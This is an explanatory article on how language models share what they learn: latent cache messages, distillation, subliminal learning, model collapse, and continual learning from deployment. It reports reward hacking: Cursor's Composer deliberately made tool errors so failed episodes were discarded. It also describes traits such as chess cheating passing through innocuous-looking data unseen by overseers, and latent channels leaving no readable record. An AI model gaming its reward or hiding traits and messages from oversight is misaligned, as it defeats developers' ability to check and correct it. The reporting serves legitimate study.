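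Other teams have connected different model families successfully by training a better converter. Deng and colleagues translated keys between GPT-Neo and Qwen with a fixed formula fitted to just 40 examples. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues first trained their converter to reproduce the cache the receiver would have built from the same text, then trained it to help the receiver answer. The first stage took 30,000 steps for six pairings of Qwen 3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights.

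With this converter, a Qwen model could solve school mathematics problems that only a Mistral model had been given, and it did better than with a text message. The converter also beat text on the two other tests used in its training, but text did better on three tests it had not been trained on. So activations can pass between model families without the collapse that Deng and colleagues saw, but a converter may work best on the kinds of task it was trained on.

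In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, two models each read one of the documents needed for a HotpotQA question, and a third had to answer. With an eight-billion-weight sender and a four-billion-weight receiver, exact matches rose from 23.8% with text to 56.0% with caches. The text message contained the complete documents, so the difference must come from how the receiver used the information. The converter had also trained on this task.

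Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, tested every pairing of a small Qwen, Gemma and Llama model on five datasets, with the evidence split between sender and receiver. Their converter, XKV, averaged 52.4 points, compared with 49.8 for an extended version of Latent Cache Flow and 48.9 for text, though text scored slightly higher on one dataset. XKV was also 6.8 times faster than text.

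The results for individual pairs make it unclear how much XKV's messages contribute. When Llama was the receiver, XKV averaged 62.7 with Qwen as the sender, 62.2 with Gemma and 62.0 with another Llama, although Llama has about five times as many weights as Qwen. With text, the receiver scored three points higher with the Llama sender than with the other two. XKV's scores could be similar because all three senders processed the evidence equally well, or because the converter mostly improved how the receiver answered and the message mattered little.

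### Messages about the wrong question

One way to test whether a latent channel communicates is to give the receiver a message about something else. Zhang and Emu (2026) did this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, using LatentMAS and two Qwen 3 models. For each question, they compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the message meant for that question, and with messages the sender had produced for other questions in the same test, keeping everything else the same.

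On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the proper message raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. Messages about other problems raised it by 8.33 points. Only the remaining 6.67 points depended on the message being about the right problem:

15.00 = 8.33 + 6.67

The test had 60 problems, so the model solved nine more with the proper message. On average, it would have solved five of those nine with a message about a different problem. Such a message might help by making the receiver reason for longer, or by showing it how to approach competition problems in general. Comparing accuracy only with and without messages would have made all nine look like the result of communication.

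| Test and model | Total effect | Effect of a message about another question | Effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 4 billion weights | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8 billion weights | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K, 4 billion weights | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8 billion weights | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, messages appeared to have almost no effect. For the smaller model, this was because two effects nearly cancelled out. Receiving a message about a different question lowered its accuracy by about six points, and replacing that message with one about the right question raised it by about five.

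Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write a latent message to itself, using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, the smaller model did about as well with its own message as with the sender's, so a second copy gave no clear benefit. On MATH-500, the larger model scored ten points higher with the sender's message than with its own.

These figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 6.67 points runs from 0.42 to 12.50, and the larger model was tested on only 40 of the MATH-500 problems, once each. Its results imply that it scored about eight points higher with a message about the wrong problem than with one about the right problem. This odd result may be due to chance, given the small sample.

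### When the content matters

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because their receivers started with different amounts of information. In Zhang and Emu's tests, the receiver had the whole question, so a message could offer only a second attempt at the same problem. Deng and colleagues' receiver lacked the answer, and it scored below the floor when it was sent a cache for a different passage. In CacheBack's test, the receiver had none of the articles, and choosing the wrong excerpts halved its accuracy. Latent messages can clearly carry facts that the receiver needs and lacks, but the evidence that they improve reasoning about a problem both models are given is much weaker.

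How far a cache can be compressed also depends on whether the receiver can read the problem. Chen and colleagues divided a four-billion-weight model's cache into 288 groups by layer and attention head, and kept only the most useful. When the receiver could also read the problem, ten groups were enough for 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. When it couldn't, accuracy was still low with 150 groups. According to Zhang and Emu, other researchers have found that compressed caches match or beat full ones on several tests. As with weight updates, a message's capacity is a poor measure of how much of it the receiver uses.

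Latent messages beat text in pairs of models with 0.6 billion weights and in models with 14 billion, so model size doesn't explain the pattern. All of these models are small by current standards. A larger model might write better summaries, leaving less for a cache to add, or it might make better use of a cache. None of these experiments tests which effect is stronger.

A bigger problem with the comparisons is unequal training. Latent Cache Flow, XKV and Chen and colleagues' method all use converters trained to improve the receiver's answers, while the models exchanging text had no equivalent training. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses adapters trained for each task, and found no detectable benefit from reusing them on a different task. A fairer test would give the text version the same training and also check what happens when the receiver gets a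 message produced for a different question. CacheBack avoids the training problem because it needs no training.

The gain in speed is much better established than the gain in accuracy, but passing activations usually leaves no record that people can read. CacheBack might avoid much of this problem. If the sender passed token numbers for the excerpts, people could read that part of the message, and only the latent steps would remain hidden.

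## Experiments on teaching a model with different weights

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and its results last even when the two models' weights don't correspond. In recent experiments, small students reached between three-quarters and nine-tenths of their teachers' scores on competition mathematics, but some fell much further behind on the same kind of problem in other languages.

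Hinton compares this to how people teach, but a human teacher gives only words, while a language model can also give the probability of every word it might have used instead.

### What probabilities add to a single answer

Suppose a teacher model is completing the sentence "She spread her toast with", and only three words are possible.

| | jam | honey | gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 70% | 29% | 1% |
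| Student's probability before training | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Push on the student if the teacher only writes "jam" | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Push on the student if the teacher gives its probabilities | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.24 |

The push is the target minus the student's current probability. When the teacher only writes "jam", the target is 100% for that word, so the student learns to avoid honey just as strongly as gravel. The probabilities tell it that honey is a good answer too. Training reduces the loss

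L = −Σ p_T(w) · log₂ p_S(w)

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for word *w*. Here the loss starts at 1.30 bits and reaches its minimum, 0.94, when the student matches the teacher. According to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, training on enough of the teacher's text leads to the same place. But the student would need about a hundred completions of this one sentence to see "gravel" once.

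Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, made small probabilities count for more by dividing a model's scores by a *temperature* before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, gravel's 1% becomes about 7%. A large network they trained to recognise handwritten digits made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities.

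They then removed every 3 from the small student network's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities had shown which other digits looked a little like a 3. To get that score, the team had to correct the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, and they used the test images to choose the correction. Without it, the student missed 133 of the 1,010 3s.

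### Training on written reasoning

Companies often keep their models' probabilities private, so outsiders can train only on the text the models produce. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives this as one reason text is the usual choice for teaching reasoning. Developers collect a teacher model's step-by-step solutions to many problems, discard those with wrong final answers, and train the student model to predict the remaining solutions.

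Thinking Machines used a public collection of this kind to train a Qwen3 base model with eight billion weights. The teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. After training on 400,000 prompts, the student scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. That is about three-quarters of the teacher's score, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives as 79.5%.

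Thinking Machines estimates that writing the solutions took 8.5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and training the student took another 3.8 × 10²⁰. Further gains would take much more computation. If the trend continued, the student would need about two million prompts to reach 70%.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

A strong teacher's solutions rarely show how to recover from a beginner's mistake. In *on-policy distillation*, the student therefore writes its own attempt, and the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each token at that point. The score for a token is

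log₂ p_T − log₂ p_S

If the student gave a word a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 12.5%, the word scores −2. Training makes low-scoring words less likely.

Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student model treated the question as arithmetic. The words that began a wrong line of thought received the heaviest penalties, while the wrong final answer received none because it followed predictably from the earlier text. A pass-or-fail score would have shown only that the attempt failed.

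Thinking Machines ran this method on the student that scored 60%, using about 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each, and raised its score to 70%. By its estimate, reaching that score by training on more written solutions would have taken about nine times as much computation if the solutions already existed, and thirty times as much if they had to be generated. The teacher was the finished eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which scores 76.0%, so the student reached 92% of its teacher's score. But the teacher had been trained from the same base model as the student, so both started with the same weights.

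The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes larger teachers, with 32 and 235 billion weights, that score 81.4% and 85.7%. On-policy distillation raised an eight-billion-weight student from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning raised it to only 67.6% in 17,920. The comparison leaves out the GPU hours used to make the teachers, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

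A teacher model can pass on the result of that search without the student having to repeat it. Thinking Machines improved a base model with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base in fewer than ten steps. In another run, the copy trained on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem and roughly matched its teacher on AIME'24. One problem can't contain the mathematics needed for the thirty on that test, so the copy must have had most of it already, like the model that improved by training only 13 numbers.

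The method is much weaker for new facts. If a student's training data never covered a company's project, the student won't mention it, so the teacher has no correct statement to reward. Thinking Machines taught a model about its internal documents by training the model on them directly, mixed with ordinary conversations. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the model's earlier version as teacher, then brought the instruction-following score back to 83% without losing the new knowledge.

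Cohere combined specialist models by averaging their weights, and developers now also do this by distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, more than ten specialised teachers scored one student's attempts. The newsletter Interconnects reports that the developers of MAI-Thinking-1 instead trained three specialists and distilled their written reasoning.

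### When the vocabularies differ

*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) separates two problems that arise when two models divide text into tokens differently. One model may have tokens that the other lacks, and the tokens may end at different points in the text. For example, Llama models treat "201" as one token, while Qwen models split it into "2", "0" and "1".

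An earlier method, GOLD, compared tokens that were spelled identically. It sorted the rest by probability and paired them by rank, so it could pair a number with a punctuation mark. None of Llama's 1,100 two- and three-digit numbers had a match in Qwen's vocabulary. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) instead spreads the student's probability for "201" over the teacher's three tokens. About 90% goes to "2", which the teacher has to predict first.

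The experiment used a four-billion-weight Qwen teacher, a one-billion-weight OLMo student and up to 7.9 billion tokens of text. A single high-end GPU is enough for such a run. On school mathematics, the student scored 32.8% with the new matching and 4.1% with GOLD. This difference measures how much bad matching lowers the student's score, not how close the student came to its teacher.

Another option is to give the student its teacher's vocabulary first. In *TokAlign* (2025), after only 235 million tokens of distillation, a one-billion-weight Pythia model changed in this way did about as well as an ordinary Pythia with seven billion weights. The distillation data included training examples for the tested tasks, so the gain may not extend to other tasks.

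### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up traits that its lessons never mention, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used a typical design:

1. Instruct the teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything but numbers, and keep 10,000 examples.
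3. Train the student on these examples without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. When they trained only a very small adapter, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all of the student's weights.

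Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. The control students trained on numbers from models without the teacher's preference. The table shows how many of the other students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

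| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

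Sharing a starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. A variant of the fruit network suggests why. Suppose it has an extra weight that multiplies every price. Raising this weight in the teacher to increase its melon prices also increases its pineapple prices. If a copy of the original network then trains only on the teacher's pineapple prices, part of the correction raises the shared weight, so the copy's melon prices rise too. A different network with separate weights for the two fruits learns only about pineapples.

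Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. But these probabilities cover animal names even where the text mentions no animals. When the team left animal names out of the comparison, almost none of the teacher's preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, while some still passed between identical models.

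Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model, the teacher, to count letters, which raised its accuracy to 95.2%. They then trained a student with the same base model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, about half of the teacher's improvement. In another test, training on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess raised the share of games in which the student tried to cheat from 10.9% to 58.3%.

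Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues called it an artefact of training with adapters, because it peaked at medium adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each adapter size and found that the effect weakened steadily as adapters grew, and that producing it by training all the weights took far more data. Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a small model.

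Dependence on context is harder to explain away. Nief and colleagues trained one student under an instruction that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 97.9% of its answers under that instruction, but in 0.9% under an instruction that called it Qwen.

A copy of the teacher can learn more from the teacher's text than a reader would find in it. An overseer who checked every number the cheating teacher wrote would have found nothing about chess. A student with different weights depends much more on what the text contains. In all these experiments, however, the student trained on the data, so they don't show that a copy picks up hidden traits just by reading another copy's messages.

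### What students fail to learn

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. As a teacher improved, its student improved at first but eventually got worse, because the teacher's predictions had become too hard to imitate. Similarly, according to *MI-Distillation* (2026), detailed explanations in written reasoning contain more information but can be harder for a small model to learn.

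Losses also vary by subject. The company DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into smaller models by training them on its written solutions. These are scores from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*:

| Test | R1, 671 billion weights | Llama student, 70 billion | Qwen student, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME'24) | 79.8 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| Competition mathematics in 55 languages | 73.5 | 29.3 | 44.6 |
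| Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 82.7 | 62.1 | 68.0 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 71.5 | 65.2 | 62.1 |

The Llama student kept 88% of its teacher's score on the original mathematics problems and 40% on the multilingual ones. The lessons may have included too few examples in other languages, or the students may have known those languages poorly from the start, and the scores don't show which.

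Small models seem to have more trouble with broad knowledge than with mathematics. Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* describes a model with three billion weights, trained only partly by distillation. It scores 94.3% on the 2026 AIME problems but 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond, where several larger models score above 80%.

Students copy errors as readily as facts, because the loss measures only disagreement with the teacher. If the teacher gives a wrong date a probability of 70%, the student's loss is lowest when it gives that date 70% too. Discarding solutions with wrong final answers removes some errors but leaves in solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Hinton and colleagues found that also training the student on the correct answers helped.

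### Training on generated data again and again

Errors can build up when each model trains on text from the one before. If a teacher uses a rare word in 1% of its sentences, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 sentences won't include it. A student trained only on a sample without the word may never use it, and then its own students can't learn it either. Researchers call this decline *model collapse*. According to the review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if no fresh real data is added, and it typically appears within a few generations if too little is added each round.

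Later models can't recover lost information from generated text alone, because of the data-processing inequality, but human text can restore it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it. This prevented collapse in language models and in diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. The final models were still worse than ones trained on real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites other work in which adding new real data in every round prevented the decline.

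Keeping the old data may not be enough to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports one result in which collapse persisted despite mixing, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. The case for adding fresh data is stronger than the case for keeping the original data.

*Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) found that when models teach one another, adding more models could make the decline worse, unless the added models had learned from human data and stayed fixed. Checking answers may also help because each verdict, like human data, adds information that the teacher did not supply.

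### One lesson for many students

Models need far more examples than people do. Someone who worked through ten problems a day would need 110 years to finish the 400,000 that Thinking Machines used. But a model wrote those solutions, and any number of student models can reuse them. If a hundred students shared them, writing the solutions would take, per student, about 2% as much computation as training that student.

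On-policy distillation is closer to an apprenticeship, because every student makes its own mistakes and the teacher has to go through each one's attempts. But a teacher model can do this automatically for many students at once, whereas Checkhov could spend his 90-hour week with only one laboratory.

Training a teacher just to teach one student is usually less efficient than training the student directly. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to an amount of training that grows with the student's size. Once one student has learned a skill, its developers can copy its weights to as many machines as they like, without teaching each copy separately.

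## Studies of learning from use

Companies already pool some of what copies of a deployed model learn in use. Mostly they save text that other copies can read, or collect records of use and train one central model on them. Google has long pooled weight changes from users' devices for its phone keyboard, but it has now built a replacement for that method that pools encrypted data instead. Measured gains range from roughly none in typing speed to a seven-point rise in the share of an agent's code that developers accept.

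### What a deployed copy keeps

*Continual learning* means learning lasting things from new experience without losing earlier abilities. Most deployed models don't do this by updating their weights. Suppose a copy of a model working for an accounting firm discovers that one client's invoices leave out tax. The discovery disappears when the session ends unless the copy saves a note or the developer later trains the model on a record of the session.

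*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional work, covers both kinds of learning with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system keeps outside the weights, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes. The accounting copy's note changes s, while later training changes θ.

### Catastrophic forgetting

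*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists several reasons for developers not to update a deployed model's weights: the cost of training, the need to repeat safety tests after every update, and the risk that new learning will overwrite old.

A small change to the fruit network shows how overwriting happens. Suppose the network calculates each fruit's price by adding that fruit's own weight to a weight both fruits share. The price of pineapples then rises from $3.00 to $4.00, while melons stay at $3.40.

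| | Shared weight | Melon weight | Pineapple weight | Melon price | Pineapple price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 | $3.40 | $3.00 |
| After training on pineapples only | 2.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 | $3.90 | $4.00 |
| After training on both fruits | 2.33 | 1.07 | 1.67 | $3.40 | $4.00 |

If the network trains only on pineapple sales, each correction raises the shared weight and the pineapple weight equally. The network then prices pineapples correctly, but its melon price is now 50 cents too high, although no melon sale showed that the old price was wrong. Researchers call large losses of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, they have known about the problem since 1989.

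The last row shows a common remedy, *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. Another remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In this example, it would keep the shared weight and the melon weight nearly constant, so most of the change would have to come from the pineapple weight.

Large language models forget too. For example, training on internal documents made Thinking Machines' model worse at following instructions. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found worse forgetting in larger models and another that found less forgetting when developers train only a small adapter.

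### Patel's case against relying on notes

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI systems won't do whole jobs as well as people if they can only pass notes from one session to the next. He imagines a beginner who plays the saxophone for one session and writes down what she learned. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes before trying. Patel says that however many students add to the notes, no text they could write would let the next one play well on the first try. He says the experience has to go into a brain at some point, and he expects the same of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

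The example suits manual skills, which people also struggle to put into words. But much office work depends on rules that can be stated in a sentence, like the one about the client's invoices. Patel's students are also all beginners, while a language model that reads a note has usually learned most of the job in training.

Another reply is that lasting skill does belong in the weights, but each copy doesn't have to update its own. A developer can train the next model on records of millions of sessions, so that every copy benefits. Patel himself imagines a base model that changes daily in this way. This method is weak on rare knowledge, because a lesson from one session in a million makes up very little of the training data.

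Patel also distinguishes updating one user's weights from pooling many users' separately updated weights back into the main model. He thinks pooling may be technically harder but expects developers to manage it eventually.

### Notes for a model with fixed weights

Tablan and colleagues tested how much a model can gain from notes alone. The model acted as a bank's customer service agent in 97 tasks, each a conversation with a customer played by another model, and it attempted every task four times. It could search about 700 policy documents. It solved a task if the bank's database ended up in the correct state.

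In the baseline, the model kept nothing between attempts. In two other conditions, it wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" after each attempt and could search these rules later. In one of these conditions, it learned only whether it had succeeded, while in the other it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The table shows average success per attempt.

| Model | No notes | Notes from pass or fail | Notes from corrections | Reading the other model's notes |
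|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Giving Mistral Large the right answer after a failure raised its success to 2.6 times the baseline. Telling it only whether it had passed or failed raised success to 1.6 times the baseline, so most of the larger gain depended on the right answers. With these corrections, the model solved nine tasks on its first attempt and 23 on its fourth.

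The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which each model read the finished notes that the other had written from corrections. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, and Sonnet gained from Mistral Large's notes even though Mistral Large solved far fewer tasks. Text can therefore carry lessons between models whose weights cannot be averaged.

Both experiments used the same 97 tasks throughout, so the notes could contain answers to tasks the models later repeated. Tablan and colleagues reply that every conversation went differently, and that a rule helped only if the model recognised the situation. That makes simple copying less likely, but there is little sign that lessons from one task helped with others. The model tried every task once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round its notes covered most of the set, but its first-attempt success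 stayed close to the baseline. The researchers think this is because each task depends on its own rule. They ran each condition once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

Notes can also fit old tasks too closely. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used a method called GEPA to rewrite an agent's instructions after it practised on a set of computer tasks. The instructions grew from five lines to 103, and much of the text was lessons about particular tasks. The agent's pass rate on the practised tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a larger set that added new tasks, it scored 54.5%, against 56.8% for the original agent. The last two percentages are consistent with as few as 44 runs per agent, in which case the scores differ by a single run.

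The team's own method rejected any change that made the agent fail a task it used to pass. With this method, the agent scored 72.7% on the larger set before practising on the new tasks and 77.3% after practising on all of them. The developers were testing their own product. Their rule applies the same idea as replay, which is to check the old work before accepting the new.

### An exam in which later work builds on earlier work

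*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, comes closer to an actual job. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, a chip team asks for a list of the bug fixes its older processor design needs. In later levels, the system uses that list to test the fixes, approve the design's security and write notices for customers. All the systems kept their weights fixed but could carry notes between levels and between tasks.

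The best of 17 systems, Claude Code running Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished 28 of the 120 tasks. It had two chances at each level, with feedback after a first failure. With one chance and no feedback, it cleared 42.2%.

These scores are weaker evidence about learning than they seem, because a system that fails a level also fails every later level of that task. Scores must therefore fall from level to level even if the system forgets nothing. Opus 5 passed the first level in 103 tasks, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. At each later level, it passed between 66% and 85% of the tasks it had not yet failed, with no steady decline, though the remaining tasks may have been the easier ones.

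The grading is also strict, because a submission must meet all of a level's criteria, which average about 27. A system that met each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 44% of levels. The automated grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of criteria, so if its disagreements were spread evenly, more than half of submissions would have at least one.

The test has no run in which the systems lost their notes between tasks, which the developers acknowledge would be needed to measure what the retained knowledge adds. Six models ran under two *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's notes and carries out its actions. They averaged 28.2% under one and 16.8% under the other, but a harness affects much more than memory.

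### Changing the weights during use

Fallah and colleagues built CLaaS ("continual learning as a service"), a system that changes a model's weights while the model is in use. It records each conversation, scores it and uses it to train an adapter, which it loads back into the running model. It keeps recent conversations and trains on each several times, because a real conversation can't be repeated.

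The test used Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. It had to follow complicated rules while a second model tried to talk it into breaking them. The second model changed its approach as Qwen3-8B improved. There were 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success at following the rules, in per cent. "Forgetting" is the average drop from the best score on an earlier group to the final score on that group, in percentage points.

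| Method | Groups not yet seen | Forgetting | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Earlier examples kept in context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| Weight updates, REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| Weight updates, PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Weight updates, SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

All three methods of updating the weights generalized to new scenarios better than putting examples in context did. Their advantage in forgetting was less consistent. The model trained with SDPO forgot half as much as the model with examples in its context, while the one trained with REINFORCE++ forgot about the same amount. SDPO also had more information to learn from, because it used written feedback and the other two methods used only scores.

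The model with examples in its context did worse than the model that had learned nothing, so it was a weak baseline. Written rules like those in the banking experiment might have done better. Resisting manipulation may also be a skill like playing the saxophone, which is harder to put into words than a bank's policies. That would help explain why text did well in the banking experiment and badly in this one.

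The forgetting scores cover only earlier scenarios of the same kind. Fallah and colleagues did not report whether the model got worse at arithmetic or translation, where catastrophic forgetting would be most damaging. The experiment also had only one learner, so it shows what one copy can gain from its own experience but not how a thousand copies could combine theirs.

### Phone keyboards

Google's keyboard, Gboard, has long used federated averaging to train a small language model across millions of phones on what their owners type. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one English-language run in which 8,616 rounds took 85 days, or about 14 minutes per round. Each round used 6,500 phones, and a phone had to wait six days before taking part again. Users benefited only when Google released a finished model, so what the phones learned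 could take weeks to reach them.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared new models with the ones already on people's phones. German users picked a suggested next word 8.3% more often with the new model, but the old one was a much simpler program based on short word sequences. In American English, where the old model was also a neural network, users picked suggestions 0.3 to 0.4% less often. Models that rank candidate words during typing raised typing speed by 0.3 to 0.8% in seven languages. To isolate what pooling adds, Google would have to compare the same network with and without what it learned from users.

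In the replacement that Daly and colleagues describe, phones no longer train anything. A phone encrypts its typing data and uploads it once, and all the training happens inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a server that the server's operator can't see into. The data can be unlocked only there, and only by programs that outsiders can inspect in advance.

The new system included more people. In the old one, many phones never received any work, and others had to stop before they finished. For Japanese, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. With the new system, an English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and gave stronger privacy, while typing speed and the rate of corrections stayed about the same.

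For these models, which have at most ten million weights, moving the data proved more practical than moving what each phone had learned from it. The same may not hold for a model with a trillion weights, but this case removes the best-known example of users' devices pooling knowledge through weights.

### Coding assistants that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains models on its users' reactions several times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe this for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a user accepts with probability *p*, the expected score is

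0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which spares programmers interruptions but is a narrow kind of knowledge.

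*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle of about five hours for Composer, an agent that writes and edits code. Each cycle turns billions of tokens from the agent's use into scores, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new version before release. In a comparison on live users, 2.3% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. The comparison doesn't show how much each cycle contributed.

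Cursor's method puts the reply to Patel into practice. The copies send records to one trainer and all receive the same new weights, so nobody has to merge anything. But mistakes also reach every copy this way. Composer's developers had been discarding examples in which it used a tool incorrectly, and the model began to make such errors on purpose when it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also began to avoid risky edits by asking questions. The developers corrected the scoring in both cases.

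### Shared notes in commercial agents

Notes spread faster than new weights because another agent can use them in its next session. GitHub (2026) describes a memory that agents share within one *repository*, the collection of files for a software project. For example, if an agent reviewing code notices that three files must always have the same version number, it saves that fact with the lines that support it. Other agents see recent notes when they start work, and check the cited lines before relying on a note. In the public preview, notes expire after 28 days.

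GitHub compared agents with and without this memory on real users' work. Developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it. Feedback on the code review agent's comments was 77% positive with memory and 75% without it. The comparison turned the whole memory on or off, so it can't separate the effect of what an agent learned from other agents from the effect of what it had saved itself.

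Anthropic offers a similar service for companies that run its agents. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store of notes that several agents can share, with different rights of access. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process called "dreaming", which looks through past sessions for mistakes and methods that recur across agents, then reorganises the notes. Developers can approve the changes first. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. No starting figure is given, so the rise could be from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%.

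### Merging users' models again and again

Pooling separately updated weights would go further than any of these systems. Each customer would have a version of the model that learned from that customer's work. Every day or week, the developer would merge all the versions into a new base model and give it to every customer, and the versions would start learning separately again. This resembles DiLoCo, except that each version would learn from real jobs instead of a random share of one collection of text.

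Averaging the weights of many customers' versions can nearly erase what only one of them has learned. Suppose one version out of 1,000 learns something that raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.5, while the others keep it at 1.0. The plain average is 1.0005. In a model that stores weights as 16-bit numbers, rounding usually removes a change that small.

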